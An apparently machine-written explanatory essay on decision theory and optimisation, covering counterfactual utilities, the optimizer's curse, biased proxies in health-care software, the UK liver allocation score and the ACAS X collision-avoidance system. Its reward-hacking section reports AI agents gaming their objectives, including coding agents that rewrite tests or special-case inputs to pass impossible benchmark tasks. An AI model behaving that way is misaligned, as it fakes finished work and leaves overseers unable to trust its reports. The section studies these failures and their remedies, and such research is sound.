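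Koch and colleagues respond by applying the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity to lotteries over the chosen action together with the outcomes of every available action, including those that never happen. Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. If the preferences also don't depend on what would have happened under other actions, the result is an ordinary utility. On this account, cycles appear only when someone uses comparisons of what actually happens, rather than the full preferences, and the set of alternatives changes from one comparison to the next.

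This shows that counterfactual utilities can be consistent if outcomes are described in more detail. Broome's question of whether the added detail justifies a different preference still applies. It seems to in the bail example, but not in the example of the two guns.

In practice, nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Suppose a trial finds that 40 of 100 patients die without a drug and 30 die with it. The drug may save 10 and kill nobody, or save 40 and kill 30. If a death caused counts twice as much as a life saved, the drug's value could be anywhere from +10 to −20, and a larger trial would not narrow that range. A hospital that judged the drug by its worst case would reject a treatment that reduces deaths by a quarter.

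The alternative is to restrict the utility. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) proves that policies can be compared from ordinary data, for every possible population, only if the utility is *additive*. An additive utility is a sum of separate terms for the outcome of each action. It can also include a term for how those outcomes combine, but only if that term is the same for all actions. The bail losses above are additive, which is why two arrest rates were enough. The "do no harm" utility is not additive because it includes an extra penalty for one combination of outcomes, survival without the drug and death with it.

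With only two actions, an additive counterfactual utility always leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility. In the bail example, adding the regret has the same effect as raising the cost of bail from 0.2 to 0.3. A court that used only these two actions could leave out the regret and argue about the cost of bail directly. With three or more actions, such as release, low bail and high bail, additive counterfactual utilities can express preferences that no ordinary utility can.

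### Stating the numbers openly

A school authority that won't spend $1 million on earthquake repairs that would prevent 0.1 deaths on average acts as if preventing a death is worth less than $10 million, even if it refuses to put a price on a child's life. If the authority published that figure, parents could challenge it and compare it with the figure implied by its spending on road crossings. Judges who impose bail on most defendants likewise trade liberty against safety, whether or not anyone calculates the rate.

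Some people object that no such rate exists. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that being unwilling to exchange a friendship for money is part of being a friend. On this view, someone who names a price has misunderstood what they are valuing. Choosing between two goods doesn't prove that a rate exists, since a judge can order bail without believing that safety and liberty are amounts of the same thing. The completeness axiom rules this attitude out, and Koch and colleagues' version is even more demanding than the usual one because it requires the decision-maker to rank a policy in one population against a different policy in another, including policies that would require knowing what would happen under every action.

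*The Application Matters* (2026), a later essay by one of the two writers behind the roulette example, objects to turning "do no harm" into a utility at all. It treats the maxim as a doctor's commitment to each patient and says that patients should weigh benefits and risks by their own values. A hospital that builds a single weight for harm into its software makes that judgment for them.

The objection is strongest where the affected person can still choose. A medical program, for example, can report the risks and leave the trade-off to the patient. An arrested person doesn't have that choice. A bail rule that treats thousands of similar cases consistently will apply some rate of exchange, even if the people who wrote it reject the idea. Those people can still state a range instead of a single number, or rule out some options whatever the benefit. Plotting results over many utilities, as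 Imai and colleagues did, would show defenders and prosecutors whether their disagreement changes which system is better. If it does, more data on arrests won't settle the disagreement, and the court has to choose a value and justify its choice.

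## What happens when a substitute goal is maximised

Once an organisation has settled its utilities, a program can estimate each option's score and pick the highest. The chosen option will usually turn out worse than estimated, even if the utilities are right and the estimates are unbiased. Better data can fix this, but it can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing.

### The optimizer's curse

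Suppose a hospital tries ten new sepsis alarms on small samples of records. Each is only as good as its current alarm, so each has a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the hospital looks at the highest of the ten, which averages 1.54. If a new alarm costs 1 to install, the hospital will buy a worthless one about 82 percent of the time.

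Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. The effect grows with the number of options.

| Equally good options compared | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more, because noise is then less likely to change which option is chosen. With two options and the same noise, the disappointment averages 0.56 if they are equally good, 0.21 if their true values are 2 apart and 0.06 if they are 3 apart. The pattern still held after *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed an error in the pair's earlier simulations.

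The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the hospital knows about such alarms in general. Suppose the true values of alarms follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and an estimate *x* has a normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes's theorem, the probability density of a true value *v*, given *x*, is proportional to

exp(−(*v* − *m*)²/2τ² − (*x* − *v*)²/2σ²)

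This peaks where (*v* − *m*)/τ² = (*x* − *v*)/σ². The result is another normal distribution, so the peak is also the mean, and solving for *v* gives

corrected estimate = *m* + *k*(*x* − *m*), where *k* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If all alarms are equally good, τ is 0, so *k* is 0 and every corrected estimate equals the mean. If τ and σ are both 1, *k* is a half. On average, the highest of ten estimates is then 2.18 above the mean, and the true value for that alarm is 1.09 above it, which matches the formula.

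The hospital can estimate τ from the results, because the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ² on average. This is a simple case of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used. A similar paper used it a year later, as one of its writers recalls in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking and only affects whether the best option is worth its price. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can change the ranking. For example, if *m* is 0 and τ is 1, an alarm with an estimate of 3 and an error of 2 drops to 0.6, while one with an estimate of 1 and an error of 0.5 drops only to 0.8 and becomes the better choice.

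The correction fails when its inputs are wrong. An alarm with a new kind of sensor may not belong to the same population as the others, and pulling its estimate towards their mean could hide a real advance. If vendors tuned their alarms on the test records, the true σ is larger than assumed. If it is 2 rather than 1, *k* should be 0.2 rather than 0.5. The formula also halves an absurd estimate of 20 to 10, when the hospital should discard it. An error shared by every estimate also shifts the mean, so shrinking towards the mean doesn't remove it.

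With 100 times as many records, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.1, and the best of ten worthless alarms looks only 0.15 better than the current one. More records don't help if the hospital is measuring something other than its real goal. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the real goal. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

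### Spending as a proxy for illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Many select patients using a type of commercial software that is applied to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used one product's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

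The software predicted each patient's medical spending in the following year, about equally accurately for Black and White patients. At the median score, actual spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

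The gap arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport, work and mistrust of doctors kept some of them from getting care. An accurate forecast of spending therefore had to understate how ill Black patients were. The software did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the problem. An auditor who checked the scores' calibration only against spending would not have found it.

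When the researchers simulated a ranking in which patients at the cut-off were equally ill, the Black share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Human review had done little to close this gap. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, but the share would have been 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each level of risk.

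Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Model predicts | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
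| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models look fairly similar in the first two columns, so a developer comparing them on accuracy might see little reason to prefer one, even though the share of Black patients nearly doubles from one model to another.

### The UK liver score

A proxy can also measure the right thing over too short a period. In 2018 the UK began offering most livers from donors who had died of brain-stem death to named adults across the country. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims were to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. For each liver, a program ranks most eligible patients by their *Transplant Benefit Score*. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, defines the score as the area between two survival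 curves:

score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ S₀(*t*) d*t*

S₁(*t*) is the probability that the patient is alive after *t* years with this liver, and S₀(*t*) is the probability without a transplant. The area under each curve is the average time the patient would live within the next five years, so the score is the expected gain over that period, usually given in days. A patient expected to live for 1,600 of the 1,826 days in that period with the liver, and 300 without it, scores 1,300.

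Before the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant simulated the scheme on 1,287 registrations from 2013. Under the old system, 93 patients died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 48 under the new one. Expected years of life rose from 4,581 to 5,262. Offering each liver to the patient who would die soonest without it also reduced the number of deaths and removals to 48, with 5,187 expected years of life, so allocating by benefit instead of need added only 75 years.

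The five-year limit matters because most recipients live that long. Models based on patients assessed in Edinburgh gave these medians.

| Age | Expected days with a transplant | Expected days without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–49 | 1,573 | 861 | 706 |
| 60 and over | 1,599 | 263 | 1,317 |

Both groups are expected to survive for close to the maximum number of days with a transplant, so almost all of the difference in their scores comes from how many days they are expected to live without one. If a typical younger patient would actually live 30 years with a new liver and a typical older patient 12, they would gain about 28 and 11 years respectively, but the score ranks the older patient higher.

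*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* recounts that a patient group pointed this out in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations explain that the designers stopped at five years because they lacked longer-term data. Data are limited even within five years, because few patients are still waiting after two, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* methods paper (2021). The organisation's statisticians used other registries to estimate a clinically plausible curve for survival without a transplant.

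In 2023 younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60, according to agediscrimination.info. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. Its evaluation partly supports this. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, with no harm to survival after transplants. Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports that 6 to 12 percent of patients, depending on the year they joined the list, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 10 to 11 percent before the scheme.

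The agency could also argue that a younger patient who misses one liver may well get another, so the usual loss is a delay rather than 28 years of life. That is fair, but the score does not count the harm from waiting. One patient quoted by PSC Support waited over three years and became too ill to work. The charities want the scheme to count quality of life on the waiting list, as well as years gained beyond the five-year limit.

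NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the scheme several times. It re-estimated the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped giving weight to whether patients without cancer were in hospital. It has also raised from 3 to 10 percent the share of livers set aside for people with certain rarer conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time. Its policy in force from October 2025, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), still includes age among the 16 patient characteristics in the score. At the end of that year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that a full review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation, but did not describe the changes. Rowe had co-written research that criticised how the score treats age.

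### Reward hacking

The liver program can only rank the patients on its list, but an agent that learns by trial and error can find actions its designers never considered. *Reward hacking* means finding actions that score well but nobody wanted. In 2016, an OpenAI agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting bonus targets instead of finishing the race, and scored about 20 percent more than human players.

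Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose a coding agent gets 1 point if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. If an honest repair passes 30 percent of the time and editing the tests works 95 percent of the time, their expected scores are 0.30 and 0.95. Once the agent has successfully edited the tests, training reinforces that method. The agent is correctly maximising expected utility, but its utility function rewards passing the tests rather than repairing the program. A learned reward model can have similar loopholes, and they may be harder to see than an editable test.

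Such cases are usually difficult to count, because a program that passes its tests may be honest work. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), avoids this problem by using tasks from two existing coding benchmarks, with the tests altered to contradict the written instructions. For example, an altered test might require an answer of 6 where the instructions imply 5. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

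In one version of the benchmark, based on repairs to real software, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 percent of the altered tasks, which had no honest solution. Agents cheated by, for example, rewriting the tests or adding special cases for the inputs being tested. The result shows that agents often put the score above their instructions when the two conflict. It doesn't measure how often they cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

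### How well the remedies work

The best evidence from a deployed system supports choosing a better target. The maker of the care-management software repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to predict an index of health and spending instead of spending alone, using the same inputs and training method. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

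That figure probably overstates the benefit of the new target a little, because the index included health and the researchers judged it by a measure of health. They also tested it on past records and did not follow patients to see who did better. Illness is also only a proxy for how much extra nursing would help. Still, the change took little effort and removed most of a large error. For coding agents, the closest equivalent is to hide the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that this cut cheating to almost nothing, though agents also did worse on tasks that could be solved without cheating.

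Developers who can't find a better target can optimise the flawed one less hard. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model to stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model harder against a small reward model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Stopping near the peak would have avoided the loss. In practice, developers can locate the peak only by checking results against the real goal, which is expensive when that means asking people.

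Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a way to limit maximisation that also bounds the expected harm. The program picks at random from the top-scoring tenth of the actions that a trusted person might take, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for that person, so the expected harm, including harm that the score leaves out, is at most ten times as great. If one engineer in 10,000 would edit the tests, the program does so at most once in 1,000 tasks. The bound is a theorem, but it depends on a good model of what trusted people do, and it is of little use where ten times the ordinary risk is unacceptable.

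A third approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. Suppose an agent faces an impossible coding task and assigns a probability of 0.9 to its user caring only about passing the tests. Editing the tests has a utility of 1 if that is right and −10 if the user wanted the instructions followed, so the expected utility is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Asking first reduces utility by 0.3 but lets the agent edit the tests only if the user agrees, so its expected utility is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. An agent certain of its goal would have no reason to ask.

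Direct evidence for this approach comes mostly from small simulations. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had a simulated robot treat its stated reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the places the designer had in mind. The robot avoided lava, which was absent from both those places and the stated reward. The coding benchmark offers more practical support. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate in another version of the benchmark fell from 54 to 9 percent. This result supports giving agents a way to refer problems to a person, whether or not the agents represent uncertainty about their goals.

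Uncertainty about the goal also helps only if the real goal is among the candidates. A transplant service could rank patients over 5, 10 and 20 years and refer a case to a panel when the order changes. That would show the effect of the five-year limit, but all three rankings would still include no penalty for the years a patient spends too ill to work.

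## Decisions in sequence and the aircraft system ACAS X

In the 9-to-1 loss table, waiting is final, but a sepsis alarm that stays silent at noon can still sound at one o'clock. Waiting may be the better choice if the next hour's readings are likely to show whether the patient has sepsis and treatment will still work by then. To compare waiting with acting now, a program needs a model of how the situation may change and of what it would do at each later step. Aircraft collision avoidance is the same kind of problem, over seconds instead of hours. Engineers have applied the theory of sequential decisions to it in a system called ACAS X, which now has an international standard.

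### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* describes repeated choice with four ingredients:

- the states that the situation can be in
- the actions available in each state
- the probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
- the cost *c*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If something from the past matters, the designer has to include it in the state. For example, changes of advice confuse pilots, so a collision avoidance model includes the previous advice in the state.

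A program that looked only at immediate costs would never alert, because an alert costs something at once and silence costs nothing until the aircraft collide. The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, adds the future. Let V(*s*) be the lowest expected total cost from state *s* onwards. Then

V(*s*) = minₐ [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × V(*s*′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The best action is the one that gives the minimum. If the problem has a last step, a computer can start there, where no future costs remain, and work backwards. This method is *dynamic programming*. Problems with no last step usually need a discount that gives later costs less weight.

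Suppose two aircraft may be on course to collide. A collision has a loss of 1 and an alert has a loss of 0.01. An alert now removes the risk, while an alert a few seconds later leaves a 0.1 chance of collision because the pilots have less time. If the conflict persists and the pilots get no alert, the aircraft collide.

1. At the later step, if the conflict persists, an alert costs 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11 and silence costs 1. The program should alert, so V is 0.11.
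2. If the conflict has gone away by then, V is 0.
3. At the present step, alerting costs 0.01, and waiting costs 0.11 times the probability that the conflict persists.

If that probability is 0.05, waiting has an expected loss of 0.0055 and is better than alerting now. At 0.2, its expected loss is 0.022 and it is worse. The two choices are equally good at a probability of about 0.09. A program with only one chance to alert should do so whenever the probability is above 0.01, so being able to alert later raises the threshold about ninefold.

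*Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, a worked example linked to the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, uses similar penalties in a fuller model. The program can advise a climb or a descent, or give no advice. The penalty is 1 if the other aircraft is within 50 metres when the two pass, and 0.01 each time the program changes its advice. The state consists of the relative altitude, the aircraft's own vertical speed, the previous advice and the time left before a possible collision. The vertical speed also changes at random from second to second. Because the time left always falls by one second per step, a computer can solve the problem in a single backward pass.

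### When the state is hidden

Instruments give an aircraft only estimates of where another aircraft is. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the program never sees the state itself. It sees observations, and it keeps a probability *b*(*s*) for each state, which together make up its *belief*. After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes's theorem gives the new belief:

new *b*(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′) × Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*)

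The sum predicts where the aircraft will have moved, and the first factor corrects the prediction with the new reading.

Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.6 that the other aircraft is slightly above and 0.4 that it is slightly below, and that the expected total costs are as follows.

| | Other aircraft above | Other aircraft below | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a climb | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.128 |
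| Advise a descent | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |

Waiting has a lower expected loss than descending, although a program that acted only on its single best estimate would advise a descent. Suppose the next altitude reading is six times as likely if the other aircraft is above as if it is below. Ignoring any movement between readings, the probability that it is above becomes 0.9 and the probability that it is below becomes 0.1. Descending then has the lowest expected loss, 0.038.

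### The rules in TCAS

Regulators worldwide require large commercial aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a backup for air traffic control and pilots' own eyes. The current type, TCAS II, sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and gives two kinds of warning. A *traffic advisory* alerts pilots that another aircraft is close. A *resolution advisory* instructs them to avoid it by climbing, descending or limiting their vertical speed.

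TCAS assumes that both aircraft will carry on roughly as they are. It divides the distance between them by their closing speed, so two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds left. If that time is below a threshold and the vertical gap looks too small, TCAS issues a resolution advisory. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* reports that the threshold ranges from 15 seconds at low altitudes to 35 at high ones, and that the full specification of the logic is 744 pages long.

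TCAS has greatly reduced the risk of collision, but its rules are hard to maintain. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, noted that engineers no longer knew the justification for some rules, and that a recent correction to one part of the logic had unexpected effects on others. The latest version contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. The rules also work poorly when pilots respond in unexpected ways. von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, say that the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, exposed this weakness.

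Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory proposed that engineers build models of aircraft, sensors and pilots, agree on how bad each outcome would be, and have a computer calculate the rules. The engineers could then adapt the system to new sensors or procedures by changing the models and rerunning the computation.

### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. ACAS Xa is the version that replaces TCAS on airliners, ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft, and ACAS Xr is for helicopters.

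*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the ACAS X tracking software represents uncertainty as a set of weighted samples, each a possible combination of aircraft positions and velocities. The samples bunch together as the readings become more certain. TCAS, by contrast, passes a single estimate to its rules.

The costs cover several kinds of event:

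- a *near mid-air collision*, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally
- starting an alert
- strengthening an advisory, for example from a climb of 1,500 feet a minute to one of 2,500
- reversing it from a climb to a descent, or the other way round
- asking for a vertical speed far from the aircraft's present one

A small reward for ending an alert discourages unnecessarily long alerts. Other constraints stop two aircraft from receiving advice to move in the same direction.

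A computer solves the Markov decision process before the system flies. In the early version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou rebuilt, it starts from the moment the aircraft pass each other and works back through 40 one-second steps. At each step, it records the expected total cost of every advisory in every state in a large lookup table. The model gives the pilot a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow a new climb or descent advisory. Once a second during flight, the aircraft's computer updates its samples, reads their costs from the table and calculates each advisory's weighted average cost. After some further adjustments, it picks the advisory with the lowest average.

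This is a shortcut, because the table is calculated as if the program will know the true state from the next second onwards. A program that uses such a table never chooses an action in order to gain information. That probably matters little here, because new readings arrive every second whatever advice the program gives.

The optimised policy can look strange. When two aircraft started at the same height, the early version waited a long time before alerting the pilot. The aircraft were unlikely to stay level with each other, and it was better to see which way the other one drifted and then send the pilot the opposite way.

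### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months adjusting the costs and produced nine versions of the table. For each one, they simulated millions of encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data, and replayed more than 100,000 real encounters involving TCAS. They compared the results with those of TCAS, listed what was unsatisfactory, changed the costs that seemed responsible and solved the problem again. They aimed to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure.

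The main measure of safety was the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The last version of ACAS X had a simulated risk ratio of 1.48 percent, compared with 3.60 percent for TCAS. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without either system, about 15 would happen with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS. These totals include near-collisions in encounters that would have ended safely without an alert, which made up more than half of the ACAS X total.

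All nine versions of ACAS X were substantially safer than TCAS in simulation, so most of the work went into making the advice acceptable to pilots and controllers. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made it infinite for any further reversal.

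The paper's summary table gives 59 percent fewer alerts and 65 percent fewer reversals than TCAS, but its text gives 50 and 68 percent. The figures here are from the table.

| Compared with TCAS | First version | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | Fewer | 59% fewer |
| Alerts that require a climb or descent | More | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | 65% fewer |
| Advice to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |

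In the two-step case, at a probability of 0.2, the program should alert at once if an alert costs 0.01. If the cost rises to 0.03, alerting now costs 0.03 and waiting costs 0.2 × (0.03 + 0.1) = 0.026, so the program waits. Holland and colleagues reduced disruptive alerts partly by raising the general cost of alerting and adding the cost for advice that differs from the aircraft's current vertical speed.

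Many of the alerts that ACAS X removed were unnecessary. Just over half of TCAS alerts near US airports involved aircraft 500 feet apart vertically, which is normal when pilots keep their distance by sight. ACAS X gave 67 percent fewer alerts than TCAS in those encounters. It strengthened its advice 6 percent more often than TCAS because it starts with the mildest advice that seems safe and strengthens it if the gap keeps shrinking.

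### What the costs mean

The ACAS X team looked for costs that would produce the behaviour it wanted, whereas the Pathfinder team started from a pathologist's answers about risk. The ACAS X costs therefore aren't utilities in the sense of the standard gamble. Read literally, the costs in the textbook example mean that one dangerously close pass is only as bad as 100 changes of advice, a trade-off few passengers would accept.

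Tuning the costs can still be reasonable. People find it hard to say how many needless alerts are as bad as a near-collision, but regulators and pilots can say which of two simulated systems they prefer. As in Wald's theorem, different weights lead to different undominated policies, so designers can adjust the costs to move between these policies until the results satisfy everyone.

However, the costs are meaningful only in the model they were tuned in. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou, who analysed a version from 2011, kept its costs but solved the problem more accurately, using finer grids of heights and climb rates. They expected fewer near-collisions. The new policies did have lower expected costs, but with fewer alerts and significantly more near-collisions. This suggests that the original costs had partly compensated for the coarse grid. When they set targets for each measure and searched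 for costs that met them, they found policies with about 15 percent fewer near-collisions than the original.

Giving a repeat reversal an infinite cost breaks the continuity axiom, because no probability of collision, however high, could then justify a second reversal, even one that was certain to save both aircraft. In practice, the infinite cost bans a second reversal, which is sensible if a pilot who hears a third conflicting instruction is likely to freeze or ignore it. A better model of the pilot might lead to nearly the same behaviour with finite costs, but a ban is simpler to check.

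Costs can also leave loopholes, like the rewards that coding agents exploit. In one case that von Essen and Giannakopoulou generated, the program advised a climb, withdrew the advice two seconds later, and advised a descent one second after that. To a pilot, this is a reversal with a brief pause. The researchers suggest that the costs may encourage this behavior, because ending one alert and starting another had a lower cost than reversing.

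Outsiders can't easily examine the trade-offs in the finished system. Stroeve reports that the published standard for ACAS Xa sets out 362 algorithms over 489 pages but leaves out the decision model and cost function used to generate the tables. An airline or a pilots' union that wanted to dispute a cost, as a nurse might dispute the 9 in the sepsis table, would have to infer it from how the system behaves.

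### Pilots, traffic and independent tests

The tables are optimal only if pilots and traffic behave as the model assumes. Suppose real pilots respond more slowly than that, so that a late alert leaves a 0.4 chance of collision instead of 0.1. In the two-step case with a probability of 0.05, the expected loss from waiting is 0.0205 instead of 0.0055, and the program should have alerted at once.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou measured how much the risk of a near-collision depends on the pilot. From the most dangerous starting position in their model, the probability was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded immediately, the highest probability from any starting position was about 2 in 100 million.

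Stroeve, at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, reached a similar conclusion with separate simulations that varied pilots' responses and the instruments' accuracy. Pilots' behaviour usually affected the risk far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa did. The international standard model assumes that a pilot takes five seconds to respond to a first advisory and 2.5 seconds for later ones. In one simulated encounter, two aircraft with such pilots passed 659 feet apart vertically. When one pilot ignored every advisory, they passed 450 feet apart, because the other aircraft received new advice and moved out of the way. When that pilot responded slowly instead, both aircraft changed course at the wrong moment and nearly collided.

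Small sensor errors could also lead to very different outcomes by changing which advisory came first. Official validation studies had simulated each encounter without altitude errors, then added the errors to the final distance. When Stroeve included the errors in the simulation itself, the estimated probability of a near-collision rose.

| Type of encounter | Increase for TCAS | Increase for ACAS Xa |
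|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Without sensor errors, ACAS Xa had a considerably lower risk than TCAS in encounters with turns or vertical changes, so the same absolute increase is a larger percentage of its risk. Its larger percentage increases therefore don't mean that it is more dangerous than TCAS. But Stroeve also suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to the simulations used to judge it, which would be a form of the optimizer's curse.

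Stroeve therefore argues that regulators should test a system with models of pilots and sensors that differ from those its designers used, just as developers test a predictor on data they did not train it on. That seems right, and it matters more for ACAS X than for TCAS, because an engineer who reads a TCAS rule may notice that it makes no sense, but nobody can read millions of table entries. Kochenderfer and colleagues foresaw this difficulty in 2010, when they wrote that confidence in the system would have to come from the methods that generated it.

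### Too many states

The early model that von Essen and Giannakopoulou rebuilt has 21 possible values for each of three quantities, the height difference and the two climb rates. With 40 time steps and 13 combinations of advice and pilot response, that makes about 4.8 million states. A grid with 101 values for each quantity has 536 million states. Adding a fourth quantity with 21 values to the original model would give it about 101 million. A computer can solve a Markov decision process fairly quickly relative to its number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of quantities, and so do the time and memory needed.

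Hidden states make exact solution much harder, because the program has to plan for every belief it could reach about them. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning a fixed number of steps ahead with hidden states is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that if the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can solve every case. These theorems concern the worst cases, and a 40-second encounter between two aircraft is far from the worst, but they explain why designers settle for shortcuts such as the one in ACAS X.

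Choosing the costs can be hard too. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou note that finding a policy that meets targets on several measures at once is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case. In their own search, they found a policy that met their targets after trying little more than 100 candidates.

Unmanned aircraft can turn as well as climb, and the designers of ACAS Xu considered it intractable to solve for both together. They solved the vertical and horizontal parts separately, so the combined advice may not be the best available. The system also gives earlier guidance for staying well clear of other traffic, and Stroeve found that following it strictly can fail. In one simulation, two drones with equal speeds met at an angle of 45 degrees. When only one followed the guidance, it kept turning away and back without getting past the other. When both followed it, they pushed each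 other further and further off course.

The tables for ACAS Xa take up 80 megabytes and those for ACAS Xu 5 gigabytes, which is a lot for aircraft electronics. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and Michael Owen trained neural networks to reproduce such a table and cut storage by a factor of about 1,000. Their training loss put extra weight on keeping the advisories in the right order, an approach close to decision-focused learning. But a network only approximates the table, so engineers have to check that it doesn't give dangerous advice between the cases they tested.

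### The Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an American Airlines jet equipped with TCAS II was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

A year later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The NTSB found that TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before the collision. The airline trains its pilots not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. TCAS worked as designed and never issued a resolution advisory, because it does not issue them below 900 feet during a descent.

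The designers chose that limit because aircraft waiting on the ground would otherwise have triggered false advice to aircraft coming in to land. Newer transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limit. ACAS Xa has the same limit, so it would not have told the crew to manoeuvre either. The NTSB simulated the accident with several kinds of equipment.

| Equipment in the simulation | Result |
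|---|---|
| ACAS Xa on the jet | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near-collision more than 90% lower |
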